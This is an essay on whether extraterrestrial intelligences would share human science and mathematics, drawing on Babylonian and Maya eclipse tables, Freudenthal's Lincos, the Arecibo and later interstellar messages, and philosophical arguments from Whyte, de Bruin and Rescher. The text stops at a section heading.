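# Would extraterrestrial intelligences share human science and mathematics?

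## What it would mean to share science and mathematics

Philosophers and astronomers disagree over whether any intelligent beings elsewhere in the universe would share human science and mathematics. Looking for signals from such beings is called SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, and sending messages to them is called METI. Both rely on the idea that anyone able to build a radio telescope must know at least some human mathematics and physics. In *Communicating with the other*, Vakoch (2015) notes that the few messages humans have deliberately sent reflect this idea, and asks whether another civilization might have a science that works perfectly well for it but does not correspond to ours.

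Much of the disagreement depends on what people mean by "same". They use the word for at least five different things, and a case from human history shows the differences more clearly than an imaginary planet does.

### Two ways to predict an eclipse

The Moon passes between the Earth and the Sun every month, but usually a little above or below the Sun. An eclipse can happen only when the Sun is near a node, one of the two points where the Moon's path across the sky crosses the Sun's. The Sun reaches a node every 173.3 days on average. Six lunar months last slightly longer, about 177.2 days, so eclipses are usually possible six lunar months apart, and occasionally only five.

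By about 575 BC, Babylonian scribes could predict when eclipses were possible using the Saros, a period of 223 lunar months after which eclipses repeat. Brack-Bernsen and Steele reconstruct the arithmetic in *Eclipse Prediction and the Length of the Saros in Babylonian Astronomy*. If *a* of the gaps between possible eclipses last six months and *b* of them last five, then 6*a* + 5*b* = 223, and the solution that keeps the short gaps rare is *a* = 33 and *b* = 5. That makes 38 possible eclipses in each Saros. Spreading the five short gaps as evenly as possible and matching one entry to a real eclipse determines the rest of the list. A Saros lasts 6,585 days plus a few hours, and the scribes added this surplus to the recorded start time of an old eclipse to predict when the new one would start. On one tablet, the surplus rises from 6 hours 20 minutes to 9 hours 20 minutes in nine equal yearly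 steps, then falls back in nine more.

More than sixteen centuries later, Maya calendar specialists in Yucatán were using the eclipse table that survives in the Dresden Codex. It covers 405 lunar months, which in its standard form is 11,960 days, or exactly 46 rounds of the 260-day calendar that these "daykeepers" used to divine people's fates from their birth dates. The table has 69 entries, six months apart except for nine gaps of five. According to Justeson and Lowry (2025), in *The design and reconstructible history of the Mayan eclipse table*, 55 of the entries mark days on which someone in Maya territory might see a solar eclipse, and the other 14 maintain the sequence of intervals. In their reconstruction, the daykeepers usually began a new table at month 358 of the old one, and about one time in five at month 223. Tables used this way would have anticipated every solar eclipse visible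 in the region for some 700 years.

Both civilizations certainly needed dated records kept over generations and the ability to count days and months and to add. Both found the pattern of six- and five-month intervals. The Babylonian scheme was based on a period of 223 months, which the Maya one used as an occasional correction. An astronomer today can also see that each table has one entry for each time the Sun passes a node, which happens 38 times in 223 months and 69 times in 405. Yet Justeson and Lowry think the daykeepers had no explicit concept of a node, which they did not need to make their table.

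The case can show how much may differ even among humans, who have the same kind of brain and see the same Moon, but not how much more might differ between species.

### Five things that "the same science" can mean

The claim that two civilizations share a science may mean any of the following, and an argument for one rarely supports the others.

1. The same truths hold for both.
2. Both possess the same concepts.
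3. Both care about the same questions.
4. Each would recognise the other's work as science.
5. Each could learn the other's science with effort.

**Truths.** Almost nobody in the debate denies that the same truths hold for everyone. The Sun, Moon and Earth line up again after 223 months, whether a scribe, a daykeeper or nobody is counting. Science could still vary greatly from place to place. The philosopher Colin McGinn suggests that thinkers on a wholly liquid or gaseous planet, with no solid objects, might produce a science quite unlike ours. He calls this "planet-relativity" in *Earth Philosophy* and adds that it implies no relativism about truth. Facts about our eclipses would also be facts on such a planet, though few of its thinkers would have reason to look for them.

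**Concepts.** To possess a concept is to be able to sort things by it and reason with it. A fact can hold for people who lack the concept they would need to state it. Three passages of the Sun through a node take 519.93 days, and two rounds of the 260-day Maya divinatory calendar take 520. Because of this near-match, eclipses kept returning to almost the same places in the calendar, and Justeson and Lowry argue that the daykeepers built their predictions on those returns. The match also held in Babylon, but no Babylonian had a 260-day calendar in which to notice it. Modern astronomers explain the returns using nodes, a concept the daykeepers lacked.

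**Questions.** In Mesopotamia an eclipse was a sign from the gods, and the scribes wanted to know what it meant for the king. According to *Science and Ancient Mesopotamia* (2018), people still responded to a lunar eclipse with a ritual to dispel its evil even after 300 BC, when the scribes could predict eclipses well. The scribes' astronomical diaries recorded the positions of the planets along with the price of barley and the level of the Euphrates, and they looked for regular periods in floods and enemy attacks too. They could calculate correct eclipse dates without knowing what force keeps the Moon on its path. A modern astronomer could accept all those dates and ask about that force instead of what the eclipse portends.

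**Recognition.** The same scribes classed astronomical tablets with incantations and the reading of sheep's entrails, as secret knowledge belonging to the great gods. *Science and Ancient Mesopotamia* broadly counts their work as science because they observed, predicted and explained systematically. Someone with a stricter definition could disagree while accepting all the dates. Whiteson and Warner, in *What If Aliens Don't Actually Do Science?*, point out that humans have never settled what counts as science, and that nobody used the word "scientist" before the 1830s.

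People can also fail to recognise science or mathematics when they see it. Willson, in a 1924 work, was the first modern scholar to realise that these pages of the Dresden Codex were an eclipse table. The physicist Mark Alford takes this kind of failure further in *On Math, Matter and Mind* (2005), a three-way debate with Hut and Tegmark. He imagines "inscrutable aliens" whose engineering works, but humans can find nothing in their behaviour that corresponds to mathematics, only what look like rules of thumb. He also imagines "pragmatic aliens" who test Fermat's last theorem on millions of examples and declare it proved. Human mathematicians would understand what the pragmatic aliens had done, but many would refuse to call it a proof.

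**Learning.** The eclipse case is fairly encouraging, because modern scholars have rebuilt most of the Maya method with no living teacher, but the work was slow. For about a century after Willson, scholars could read the table but had not learned how to renew it. They assumed that each new table began where the old one ended, and Justeson and Lowry calculate that daykeepers who did this would soon have encountered eclipses that the table did not list. Learning would fail altogether if, unlike the Maya, a civilization predicted eclipses from many millions of separate rules, with no pattern among them that a human could hold in mind. Its dates would be right, so the same truths would hold for it as for us, but no human would ever learn its science.

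### Convergence, incommensurability and conceptual schemes

Three terms from philosophy recur throughout the debate. One is "conceptual scheme", the system of concepts an inquirer uses to sort and describe the world. The daykeepers' scheme included the 260-day round, while the modern astronomer's includes orbits and nodes.

Convergence is the claim that independent inquirers into the same world end up with the same concepts and theories. For example, Floyd Lounsbury, a scholar of Maya calculation, proposed a reconstruction in which the daykeepers took 49 lunar months to last 1,447 days, which puts the average month within a few seconds of its true length. Justeson and Lowry report that the same ratio occurs in an unpublished proposal Isaac Newton wrote around 1699. If Lounsbury is right, people with no contact arrived at the same ratio. This is less surprising than it sounds, because few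 ratios of small whole numbers fit the Moon so well, and anyone looking for one has a good chance of finding this one. Defenders of convergence make the much larger claim that strangers would agree on whole theories.

Two theories are incommensurable if there is no common set of concepts in which both could be stated and compared. Theories can differ without meeting this condition. Maya and modern accounts of eclipses use different concepts, but both count days, so anyone can compare 519.93 days with 520 and see how well they agree. If two sciences were incommensurable, nobody could make such a comparison or say where they conflicted. Philosophers dispute whether this idea is coherent. McGinn, in *On the Concept of a Conceptual Scheme*, argues that humans cannot form the concept of many mutually untranslatable schemes, whether or not such schemes exist.

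### The two poles of the debate

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, is at one end of the range of views, holding that mathematics is the same for humans, computers and extraterrestrials. In his part of the debate with Hut and colleagues, he compares it to the street map of a city that exists before anyone explores it. Explorers may miss some back alleys, but any intelligent being will find the main squares and the boulevards between them, wherever it starts. He thinks physics is universal too, because he takes the physical world to be a mathematical structure. *Shut up and calculate* (Tegmark, 2007) argues that a complete description of that world would have to make sense to aliens or supercomputers with no grasp of human concepts. He counts protons, molecules and stars among those concepts, because people introduced them for convenience and could in principle calculate everything without them.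 He expects all inquirers to be able to share the equations.

Rescher, in *Extraterrestrial Science*, treats science as an interaction between nature and its inquirers, whose bodies and culture help shape the result. The philosopher Norman Swartz (2001), in *Beyond Experience*, emphasizes imagination. He sees nothing inevitable in humans having arithmetic, geometry or physics, and thinks humankind was no more bound to get Newton's physics than Beethoven's music. *Xenology* reports that the Soviet astronomer Gindilis spoke of "nonintersecting systems of knowledge", meaning that civilizations in the same cosmos might reach extremely different conclusions about it.

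Piet Hut, who debated Alford and Tegmark, holds a view different from either pole. He expects science to come ever closer to the truth and, along the way, to become something that nobody alive can conceive. On his view, two civilizations might have little in common today but agree in the very long run.

### Why realism about mathematics does not settle it

Realists about mathematics, also called Platonists, hold that numbers exist independently of minds. Even if they are right, extraterrestrials might not share our mathematics, because realism is a claim about what makes arithmetic true, not about which truths a mind comes to think about. Arithmetic contains infinitely many truths, and any civilization will only ever think of finitely many, so two civilizations could hold only true beliefs about arithmetic and still have very few of them in common.

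If mathematical realists are right, zero existed all along, yet generations of capable mathematicians worked without it. Swartz recalls being shocked to learn how late people came to the symbol for zero and to the idea that zero is a number.

Tegmark's street map combines two claims about mathematics. The first, which follows from realism, is that mathematical structures exist before anyone studies them. The second is that everyone who studies mathematics reaches the same structures. This depends on how inquirers explore and how the structures are connected, so it needs its own evidence. It may well be true, but a realist could deny it and expect extraterrestrials to spend their whole history on mathematics that no human has studied.

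The question is just as open if we reject realism. Alford regards mathematics as one human mental activity among others, and he compares the sense that it is inevitable to the way a native speaker stumbles over an ungrammatical sentence. Yet he allows that humans might agree about mathematics with every alien they meet. In his exchange with Hut and colleagues, he says this would show only that our minds are alike in certain respects.

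### Why the question became practical

The answer had no practical importance until the middle of the twentieth century, when radio telescopes became good enough to pick up a strong transmitter at the distance of the nearer stars. In 1960 the astronomer Frank Drake used one to listen for signals from two of those stars. In the same year the logician Hans Freudenthal published Lincos, a language for talking to other worlds. As Vakoch describes it, Lincos starts with mathematics, moves on to time and human behaviour, and then covers space, motion and mass. Anyone who writes such a language has to decide what the reader already knows. By 1962 J. Robert Oppenheimer, quoted in *Xenology*, was asking whether humans would be able to understand another civilization's science at all. Engineers soon had to decide what recipients might understand when they designed an engraved plaque for a spacecraft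 in 1972 and the Arecibo radio message in 1974.

Searching by radio also led SETI researchers to ask only about beings with technology. There may be dolphin-like intelligences in the oceans of other planets, but a radio search would never find them, because they build no transmitters. The usual argument, repeated in *Culture in the Cosmos*, is that beings would need to know some of our mathematics to build technology.

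No one has yet received an extraterrestrial message that could test these ideas, but people have begun to ask the same question about AI systems, which can be studied now. The makers of an AI system give it data and a goal, and training shapes the distinctions it uses to reach that goal. An AI-discovered concept is a distinction or quantity that a trained system uses and that its makers did not supply. For example, a program might learn to predict eclipses from nothing but a list of past dates. It might use a quantity that follows the Sun's distance from a node, one that keeps the place in a 520-day count, as a daykeeper would, or one that no astronomer has ever named. The predicted dates could be equally good in all three cases, so the program's makers would have to look inside it to find out which quantity it uses.

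## How interstellar messages rely on shared mathematics

The sender of an interstellar message cannot question or correct its readers, so the message has to begin with something they already know. Nearly every designer has begun with numbers. Lemarchand (2008) reports in *Counting on Beauty* that SETI researchers also expect to be able to refer to shared physics and chemistry.

Transmitting the characters of a message accurately is easier than getting the message understood. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) cites Claude Shannon's theorem that some encoding will carry a message almost without error through any level of noise. No such theorem covers interpretation. *The Interstellar Laser Beacons Hypothesis and the Cosmic Lighthouses Project* (2026) models a sender on a limited budget who wants to influence what the receivers do. Once the signal arrives, success depends on the chance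 that they interpret it multiplied by the chance that they then act as the sender hoped, so the sender cannot succeed if the receivers have no chance of interpreting the signal.

### Lincos, a language taught through itself

In *Towards a Cosmic Language*, Freudenthal (1980) explains how he intended recipients to learn Lincos from messages written only in Lincos. He assumes that they have humanlike mental faculties, though not necessarily humanlike bodies, and that they will recognize the signals as a language and try to decode them. The words are radio signals of various lengths and wavelengths, and pauses serve as punctuation. Longer pauses mark stronger breaks, a convention he expects any recipient to understand without explanation.

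The first texts are about numbers. Three pulses stand for three and four pulses for four. A receiver can follow this only if it already separates events, counts them, and takes a row of pulses to represent their number rather than the row's duration.

The sender next introduces relations between numbers, and Freudenthal shows how easily a receiver could misread them. Suppose the sender transmits four pulses, POF, two pulses, RIK, and six pulses, where POF and RIK are unknown signals. The sender means POF as "plus" and RIK as "equals", but a receiver could also read POF as "equals" and RIK as "subtracted from", which gives "4 equals 2 subtracted from 6". More examples would not help, because *a* + *b* = *c* is true exactly when *a* = *c* − *b* is. Freudenthal therefore proposes introducing one unknown signal at a time. The sender first transmits four pulses, RIK, and four pulses, then repeats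 the pattern with other numbers, and sends sums only once the meaning of RIK is clear.

Even this relies on the receiver to infer the right meaning. A receiver who sees RIK only in true equations could read it as "is no greater than" instead of "equals". To rule that out, the receiver has to notice that RIK never stands between 3 and 4, and conclude that it cannot. In a passage on Lincos that The Real Samizdat reproduces, Umberto Eco says such a reader must already have the principles of identity and non-contradiction, and the habit of inferring a constant rule from many similar cases. He thinks the habit is a big assumption, since there might be cultures whose rules of thought vary with time and circumstance.

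Once the receiver has learned the four operations, "equals", "greater than" and "less than", the sender pairs rows of pulses with binary numerals, so that thirteen pulses become 1101. The sender then introduces variables by transmitting 3 + 7 = 7 + 3, 3 + 11 = 11 + 3 and several more equations of the same form, followed by 3 + A = A + 3. The receiver should infer that A stands for any number, although a single number it had not met before would fit just as well. Next, the sender transmits pairs of formulas in which the second follows from the first, with a new word between them that means "implies". To learn this word, the receiver must already understand that one statement can follow from another. Bassi, in *Were it Perfect, Would it Work Better?*, notes that Freudenthal deliberately leaves out any formal definition of a natural number. Freudenthal teaches by example throughout, and names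 a set, such as the prime numbers, only after showing some members and some non-members.

Freudenthal's background may have influenced these choices. Shells and Pebbles' *A Genealogy of Freudenthal's Lincos, Part II* (2026) argues that intuitionism played a pivotal role in Lincos. Intuitionism is the philosophy of his mentor L. E. J. Brouwer, who held that mathematics is a construction of the mind. It is an odd influence on a language meant to be universal, because most human mathematicians never adopted it, though a reader could learn the pulses and sums without sharing it.

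To teach time, the sender transmits a word for "duration", a long dash, "equals", a word for "second" and a number. It then repeats the message with a longer dash and a larger number. The receiver must measure the dashes and see that the numbers are proportional to their lengths, but it doesn't need to already know what a second is.

Explaining behaviour demands much more of the receiver. Freudenthal uses a sort of radio play in which characters set one another mathematical problems, because mathematics is the only subject they have. In one of Bassi's examples, Ha asks Hb for the *x* such that 4*x* = 10. Hb answers 10/4, and Ha replies with a word meaning "bad". Hb then tries 1/4, which is also bad, and 5/2, which is good. Since 10/4 is a true answer, the receiver can work out that "good" differs from "true", provided it can guess why anyone would object to a fraction that isn't in lowest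 terms. It must also know what a conversation is and realise that this one is fictional. In Bassi's account, receivers need a language of their own that handles context, presupposition and implication essentially as human languages do.

The sender returns to measurement to explain space and motion. Two characters who perceive the same event at different times must be in different places, and the delay gives the distance between them. The wavelengths of light from hydrogen fix the unit of length. Newton's law of gravitation fixes the unit of mass, which the receiver calculates by comparing the formula with, in Freudenthal's words, "the law of his own Newton". The receiver therefore also needs the concept of mass. Lemarchand uses "mass" in Newton's and Einstein's mechanics to illustrate what he calls semantic incommensurability, in which two parties use one term with clearly different meanings.

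### From numbers to physics

*Testing SETI Message Designs* (Busch and Reddick, 2009) describes a blind test of a language of this general kind. Busch, a planetary scientist, composed a message of about 75 kilobits. Reddick, a physicist, received it without the first 10 to 20 per cent and with about 2 per cent of the rest missing, to simulate tuning in late and occasional instrument failures. She worked mostly with pencil and paper.

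She first noticed two strings that were far more common than any others and occurred almost equally often. One often came immediately before the other, but never immediately after it. She concluded that the first was a closing bracket and the second an opening bracket, because statements follow one another but nobody writes an empty pair of brackets. Some bracketed statements had the same string on both sides of a sign, and others had different strings around a different sign. She inferred that these signs meant "equals" and "does not equal". The "does not equal" sign removes the difficulty with RIK. She then worked out the arithmetic, and after that *e*, π and the square root of −1.

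The next block introduced physics through numbers without units, such as the ratio of the proton's mass to the electron's, about 1,836, and used formulas to link them to a system of units. Reddick found this transition the hardest part of the message. She then quickly recognised the chemical elements, the Sun, the planets and the oxygen in the Earth's atmosphere. The decoding took her about twelve hours. Five undergraduates each spent up to an hour on the same message, and three found the brackets.

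The test shows that a short message can contain enough information for someone who already knows the physics to decode it. It cannot show much more, because Busch and Reddick had learned the same physics. Reddick recognised the formulas for water, hydrogen and oxygen and used them to decode the rest of the chemistry faster, which Busch had not intended.

The mathematician Carl DeVito and the linguist Richard Oehrle proposed a different approach in the early 1990s. Their language resembles Lincos in its syntax but builds its vocabulary on the facts of science, moving from counting to chemistry and then to physical units. Chemistry is useful because each element can be identified by a whole number, the number of protons in its nucleus. Hydrogen has 1, carbon has 6 and oxygen has 8. A receiver who can count and has sorted matter into elements could match the numbers to the elements. The sender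 could then define a unit of mass as the mass of a given number of atoms of a particular element. This requires the receiver to have the idea of an element and to know that matter is made of atoms.

In *On the Universality of Human Mathematics*, DeVito says that the natural numbers exist independently of us but that the rest of mathematics might exist only in human minds. He still thinks humans could explain all of it to any race whose members can count, because mathematicians can build the rest from the natural numbers. This leaves open whether every intelligence would count. Even for those that do, his argument shows only that all of human mathematics can be reached from the natural numbers, and they might see no point in many of the steps.

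### The Arecibo picture

The best-known message uses no language. In November 1974 the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico sent 1,679 binary characters towards M13, a cluster of stars about 25,000 light-years away, by switching between two frequencies. The designers hoped that the receivers would count the characters and find that 1,679 is the product of two primes, 23 and 73.

Making a message's length the product of two primes limits the number of rectangles it can form. Excluding a single row or a single column, a string of 1,680 characters can be arranged in 38 ways, with rows of 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and many other lengths. A string of 1,679 can be arranged in only two ways, as 73 rows of 23 or 23 rows of 73.

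The picture appears only when the signal is arranged in rows of 23 characters. The 24th character then lies directly below the first, and the 47th below the 24th, so a vertical line is a series of 1s spaced 23 apart in the signal. In rows of 73, those 1s are 23 columns apart within each row and shift four columns to the left with each new row, so the line breaks up into slanting dots. Whyte's *Mathematical SETIbacks* describes the result as nonsensical but not random-looking, and the designers hoped that anyone who got it would try the other arrangement.

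The receiver must therefore treat the two frequencies as two symbols, count the symbols without missing any, know how to factor a number, think to arrange the symbols as a flat picture, and then interpret it. According to *The Arecibo message of November, 1974* (1975), the picture contains a counting scheme, five atoms important to life, the building blocks and double helix of DNA, a human being, the solar system and the telescope itself. Whyte suspects that only those who already know such drawings would recognise the human and the telescope, and that the DNA bases have so little structural detail that other humans might not make them out.

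Humans have failed at a similar task. Some years earlier, the message's main designer, Frank Drake, had sent a 551-character picture to the handful of people who had attended a 1961 meeting on extraterrestrial intelligence. (551 is also a product of two primes, 19 × 29.) According to Scientific American's *The Arecibo Message, Earth's First Interstellar Transmission, Turns 50*, only one of them, the engineer Bernard Oliver, worked out how to decode it. The recipients had every mathematical concept they needed, so shared mathematics is not enough to ensure that a message can be decoded.

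### From Cosmic Call to the latest proposals

The Cosmic Call messages, which a radar station at Evpatoria in Crimea transmitted in 1999 and 2003, contain a series of pictures that teach symbols for numbers and operations and then move on to physics. Each page has 16,129 characters, or 127 × 127. Because 127 is prime, a receiver can arrange the characters into only one rectangle, the square. But Whyte reports that the designers chose this format largely for aesthetic reasons. They also included synchronization marks, so a receiver could find the length of a row by looking for repeating features.

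In *A Beacon in the Galaxy* (2022), Jiang, Li and colleagues propose a 13-part successor to the Arecibo message, about 204,000 binary digits long. They concede that receivers might not recognise mathematics in its human form, but they think binary is likely to be universal because it needs only two opposed states. They decided against opening with prime numbers, since this might confuse the receivers and would make the first line a different length from the others. Their header is instead a run of 0s, a run of 1s and another run of 0s, which indicates the length of each line. According to a Scientific American article on the design, the idea of number is nearly universal but the shapes of numerals are arbitrary, which is one reason to send pictures made of binary characters.

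The first page shows the digits beside matching numbers of dots and ends with the primes from 2 to 89, as a sign that something intelligent made the message. Arithmetic, powers, roots and algebra come next. The message bases its units on hydrogen. A hydrogen atom can flip from one spin state to another and emit radiation with a wavelength of about 21.1 centimetres. The unit of time is how long this wave takes to complete one cycle, about 0.7 billionths of a second. To understand these units, the receiver must share quite a lot of our physics and pick out this one property of hydrogen.

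Reading the date requires even more shared knowledge. Jiang and colleagues give it as the age of the universe, about 6.19 × 10²⁶ of those cycles, and want it to be accurate to the year. But human astronomers know that age only to within about 20 million years. Receivers with correct physics and a better estimate of the age would still misread the date unless they worked out which inaccurate figure the senders had used.

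Later proposals differ widely in how much they assume. *The Last Arecibo Message* (2024) describes a student-designed message of 5,513 bits, with more mathematics and astronomy than the original Arecibo message and no human biology. Esposito and Fionda (2024), in *A Geometric Framework for Interstellar Discourse on Fundamental Physical Structures*, start with advanced physics. They use brackets with arrows to represent objects such as vector fields, which assign a size and direction to every point of space, and send each symbol as a picture of 7 rows and 5 columns. They hope to interest very advanced readers, who would already have to know this branch of geometry and have something like human vision. They admit that requiring vision limits their audience.

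*Strategic Communication Protocols for Interstellar Objects Using a Threat-Communication Viability Index* (2025) proposes greetings based on π, *e* and the golden ratio, for instance by turning the digits of π into musical intervals. The value of π is the same everywhere, but its digits depend on the number base, beginning 3.1415 in base ten and 11.001 in binary. The paper also quotes the radio astronomer Alexander Zaitsev, who suggested transmitting at the wavelength of the hydrogen line divided by π, about 6.72 centimetres. This avoids digits, though recipients who knew both numbers would still have to think of dividing the wavelength by π.

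*A Firefly-inspired Model for Deciphering the Alien* (2025) questions the search for signals that resemble human technology and recommends studying how Earth's other species communicate.

### De Bruin: true everywhere, but not used everywhere

At a 1971 conference on extraterrestrial communication, the historian William McNeill doubted that humans could understand an alien signal. Francis Crick, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, replied that McNeill had forgotten mathematics, a natural language both sides would share. According to Whyte, most attendees agreed with Crick.

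Crick assumed that mathematics is a universal language, and the philosopher Boudewijn de Bruin sees two problems with this common assumption. In *Wittgenstein's Philosophy of Mathematics and the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, de Bruin (2001) accepts that mathematical statements are true everywhere in the universe. But a sender can use mathematics only if the receivers use it too, and they might not, even though it is true. Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined people who price timber by the area it covers instead of its volume, and de Bruin takes such cases to suggest that a different way of life could produce different mathematics. He adds that our arithmetic grew out of activities like sharing nuts, and our geometry out of dividing land, so beings that did neither might never have needed arithmetic or geometry.

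De Bruin admits that the timber example is weak. Thinking it through requires changing so much else about these people that it becomes unclear whether the example describes a coherent culture. His general point does not depend on it. The Babylonians never used a 260-day calendar to predict eclipses, though it would have worked for them too. But he does not show that anyone could build radio equipment without any of the arithmetic in the messages, and only those who can build such equipment can read a radio message.

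De Bruin also denies that mathematics is a language. The first part of a message can teach the symbols for the second, but the receiver would still need to know that the first part is a key, and that it should be applied to planets rather than to a helium atom. Explaining this would require another key, which would need its own key, and so on without end. He concludes that a search of this kind can find only beings much like ourselves.

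This argument would also rule out decipherments that have succeeded. Reddick worked out the brackets and equals signs without a key. She could do so because she shared habits with the sender, such as expecting the most frequent signs to be punctuation. Wittgenstein similarly answers the regress by saying that people understand words because they have learned to use them, not because they hold an endless series of interpretations. De Bruin's regress therefore shows that no message can supply everything its readers need, and that some of their habits of inference must already match the sender's, but it does not show that a message must fail.

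### Whyte's open texture

Jennifer Whyte argues that receivers could miss the point of the number 1,679 even if they resembled us in body, institutions and technology and had the concept of a prime number. She still thinks it reasonable, and probably correct, to regard mathematics as the best available basis for a message.

She borrows the term "open texture" from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, who introduced it in 1945. A concept has open texture if a case could arise in which its content would not settle whether it applies. Waismann's example is a cat that grows to a gigantic size or comes back from the dead. The concept "cat" does not settle whether such an animal is still a cat, so speakers have to decide. Open texture differs from vagueness, which causes trouble in ordinary use. People can use "cat" without trouble until such an animal appears, but they may already disagree over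 whether something salmon-coloured is pink or orange.

Waismann thought that mathematical concepts were usually free of open texture, the possibility of new cases that a concept's definition doesn't settle. Whyte cites Imre Lakatos's history of the polyhedron, the family of solids that includes the cube, as a counterexample. Mathematicians argued for over a century about whether a solid shaped like a picture frame, with a hole through it, was a polyhedron. They could not settle this by consulting Euclid, so they had to choose whether to include it.

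Whyte's evidence about primes comes from the number 1. Euclid defined a prime as a number "measured by an unit alone", which leaves unclear whether 1 qualifies. The modern definition excludes 1 for the sake of the fundamental theorem of arithmetic, by which every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way, apart from their order. If 1 were prime, then 6 would be 2 × 3, but also 1 × 2 × 3 and 1 × 1 × 2 × 3. Mathematicians could have kept 1 as a prime and added an exception to the theorem. According to the historical work she cites, the definition excluding 1 became universal only in the early twentieth century. She concludes that people chose where to draw the concept's boundary, on grounds of convenience and elegance, and that others might have chosen differently.

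She acknowledges that nothing in the Arecibo message depends on whether 1 is prime, so she tells two fables about decisions that would matter more.

On Twin-Prime Earth, ancient mathematicians cared more about numbers and less about geometry than the Greeks did. They noticed pairs such as 11 and 13, or 17 and 19, that differ by two and have no smaller divisors except 1. They proved that there are infinitely many such pairs (Whyte assumes for the story that this is true), and every engineer learns the proof at school. Later they found indivisible numbers without a partner, and voted to reserve the word "prime" for members of pairs. So 73 is prime there because 71 is its partner, but 23 is not, since 21 is 3 × 7 and 25 is 5 × 5. The planet's astronomers therefore see 1,679 (23 × 73) as a prime multiplied by an unimportant number, and have no reason to arrange it in a rectangle.

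In the World of Pure Imagination, by contrast, mathematicians adopted abstract number systems early and used the word "prime" in all of them. One example is the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form *a* + *b*i, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. In this system 23 is still prime, but 73 splits into (8 + 3i) × (8 − 3i). So 1,679, which is 23 × 73, has three prime factors there, and different ones in other systems. Whyte fears that people familiar with so many kinds of primes would find the factors 23 and 73 no more remarkable than "carthorse" being an anagram of "orchestra".

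### What the receivers would lose

The twin-prime astronomers can still factor the number by division. If they try 2, 3, 4 and so on, they reach 23 at the 22nd attempt, and the other side of the rectangle is 73, whatever they call it. Whyte agrees that they could do this, but in her view they lack the prompt to do so. With countless ways to analyse a signal that may be noise, they might never try this one.

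How much the cue matters depends on the message, as the twin-prime astronomers' view of each length shows.

| Message | Length | Factors | Are both twin primes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drake's earlier test picture | 551 | 19 × 29 | Yes |
| Arecibo message | 1,679 | 23 × 73 | No |
| Cosmic Call page | 16,129 | 127 × 127 | No |
| *The Last Arecibo Message* | 5,513 | 37 × 149 | No |
| One symbol of Esposito and Fionda's | 35 | 5 × 7 | Yes |

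Frank Drake's picture messages rely on the receiver noticing that the number of bits is the product of two primes, which give the picture's dimensions. His first picture, from 1961, had 551 bits (19 × 29), and the Arecibo message, broadcast in 1974, had 1,679 (23 × 73). On Twin-Prime Earth, a hypothetical world where mathematicians single out twin primes (primes that differ by two from another prime) instead of primes in general, 551 would still be special because 19 and 29 are both twin primes. The number 1,679 would not be, because 23 is not a twin prime. A receiver there who had only number theory to go on would have some trouble decoding the Arecibo message.

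But receivers can use other clues. When Reddick looked at a Cosmic Call message, she changed the width of the window in her text editor until the picture appeared. Busch and Reddick call this deciphering trivial. She knew that earlier messages were pictures and she has human eyes, so her success alone would prove little about extraterrestrials. But a computer can find the right width without either advantage. *Local Compositional Complexity* (2025) describes a score for how far a signal has structure built up from local parts, and tests it on the Arecibo message at different widths. The score identified the right width without using primes or information about familiar shapes. *The Search for Technosignatures* reports a simulation in which receivers with no prior knowledge of the message correctly inferred that it was two-dimensional.

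Receivers also wouldn't need primes to see that the signal deserved attention. Drake told the guests at Arecibo that, for a few minutes, the Earth was 10 million times brighter than the Sun at the transmission's frequency. Astronomers who saw that would probably try more than one analysis.

The first fable also has a problem, because its mathematicians could not factor even numbers into their kind of primes. The number 2 has no twin, since its neighbours at a distance of two are 0 and 4, so no even number, such as 10, is a product of twin primes. To state a theorem about how numbers factor, they would need a name for all the indivisible numbers. Whyte explains the exclusion of 1 from the primes on Earth by this same wish for a tidy theorem, and it would lead her twin-prime mathematicians towards our concept under another name. They could then recognise the list of primes in *A Beacon in the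 Galaxy*, though 9 of its 24 members have no twin. The second fable has a simpler problem, which is that a picture cannot have 8 + 3i rows. Anyone who wants a rectangle must go back to ordinary whole numbers, where 23 × 73 is the only choice.

Whyte claims only that such histories are possible, and says that they need not be likely. Her argument shows that sharing the concept of a prime does not guarantee that a receiver will read the message, but it gives no reason to expect failure. Designers can also guard against the problem easily. The synchronization marks in Cosmic Call and the header in *A Beacon in the Galaxy* indicate the length of a row, and Esposito and Fionda would add a short pause after each row. A receiver that has never thought about primes could use any of these, as long as it has some reason to put one row beneath another and look for a picture.

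## The argument that one universe yields one science

Message designers usually use a four-step argument to justify starting with mathematics and physics. Rescher, who rejects the argument, named it the "one-world, one-science argument".

1. There is one nature, and its laws are the same everywhere.
2. Inquiry succeeds only by tracking those laws.
3. Successful inquirers therefore reach the same science.
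4. Two civilizations with successful sciences therefore have something to talk about.

The physicist Edward Purcell (1960) presented an early version of this argument to the staff of Brookhaven National Laboratory in *Radioastronomy and Communication Through Space*. He first explained why distant civilizations would have to talk rather than visit. Even a rocket that turned matter and antimatter into energy with perfect efficiency would need a launch mass 14 times its final mass to reach 99 per cent of the speed of light. A round trip would require it to speed up and stop twice, which raises the ratio to 14⁴, or about 40,000, so carrying 10 tons to a place 12 light-years away and back would take a 400,000-ton rocket. Sending a ten-word telegram over the same distance would cost about a dollar in electricity.

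Purcell thought that humans and their extraterrestrial correspondents would have plenty to discuss, because they would share mathematics, physics, astronomy and inorganic chemistry. He left open whether the extraterrestrials' organic chemistry had developed like ours. The conversation could start with the shared subjects and then move on to less familiar ones.

His lecture also contains good evidence for step 1. Physicists have measured the frequency of the radio waves that hydrogen atoms emit at 1,420,405,750 cycles per second. Radio telescopes pick up the same emission from gas all over the Milky Way, shifted slightly because the gas is moving, and Dutch astronomers used those shifts to map the gas. That would hardly have been possible if hydrogen behaved differently elsewhere.

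The astronomer Carl Sagan made the argument famous. He was answering the worry that two civilizations would differ so much in culture and surroundings that they would have nothing in common to discuss. He replied that they would share mathematics and the laws of physics, since these are the same for all intelligent beings. In his book *Cosmos* he called science and mathematics the common language of technical civilizations. The physicist Steven Weinberg likewise expected alien scientists to have found the same physical laws we have. The assumption is still common. Whyte quotes a report from the Keck Institute for Space Studies that was meant to assume as little as possible but still treated mathematics, physics, chemistry and information theory as universal.

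"The laws of physics" can mean what nature does or what physicists write down, and step 3 shifts from the first meaning to the second. Babylonian and Maya astronomers predicted eclipses without a law of gravitation. A defender could reply that eclipse tables are too modest a success, and that inquirers who achieved more would have less freedom in which laws they wrote down. The argument would then need a standard of success demanding enough to remove that freedom.

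### Only civilizations with transmitters count

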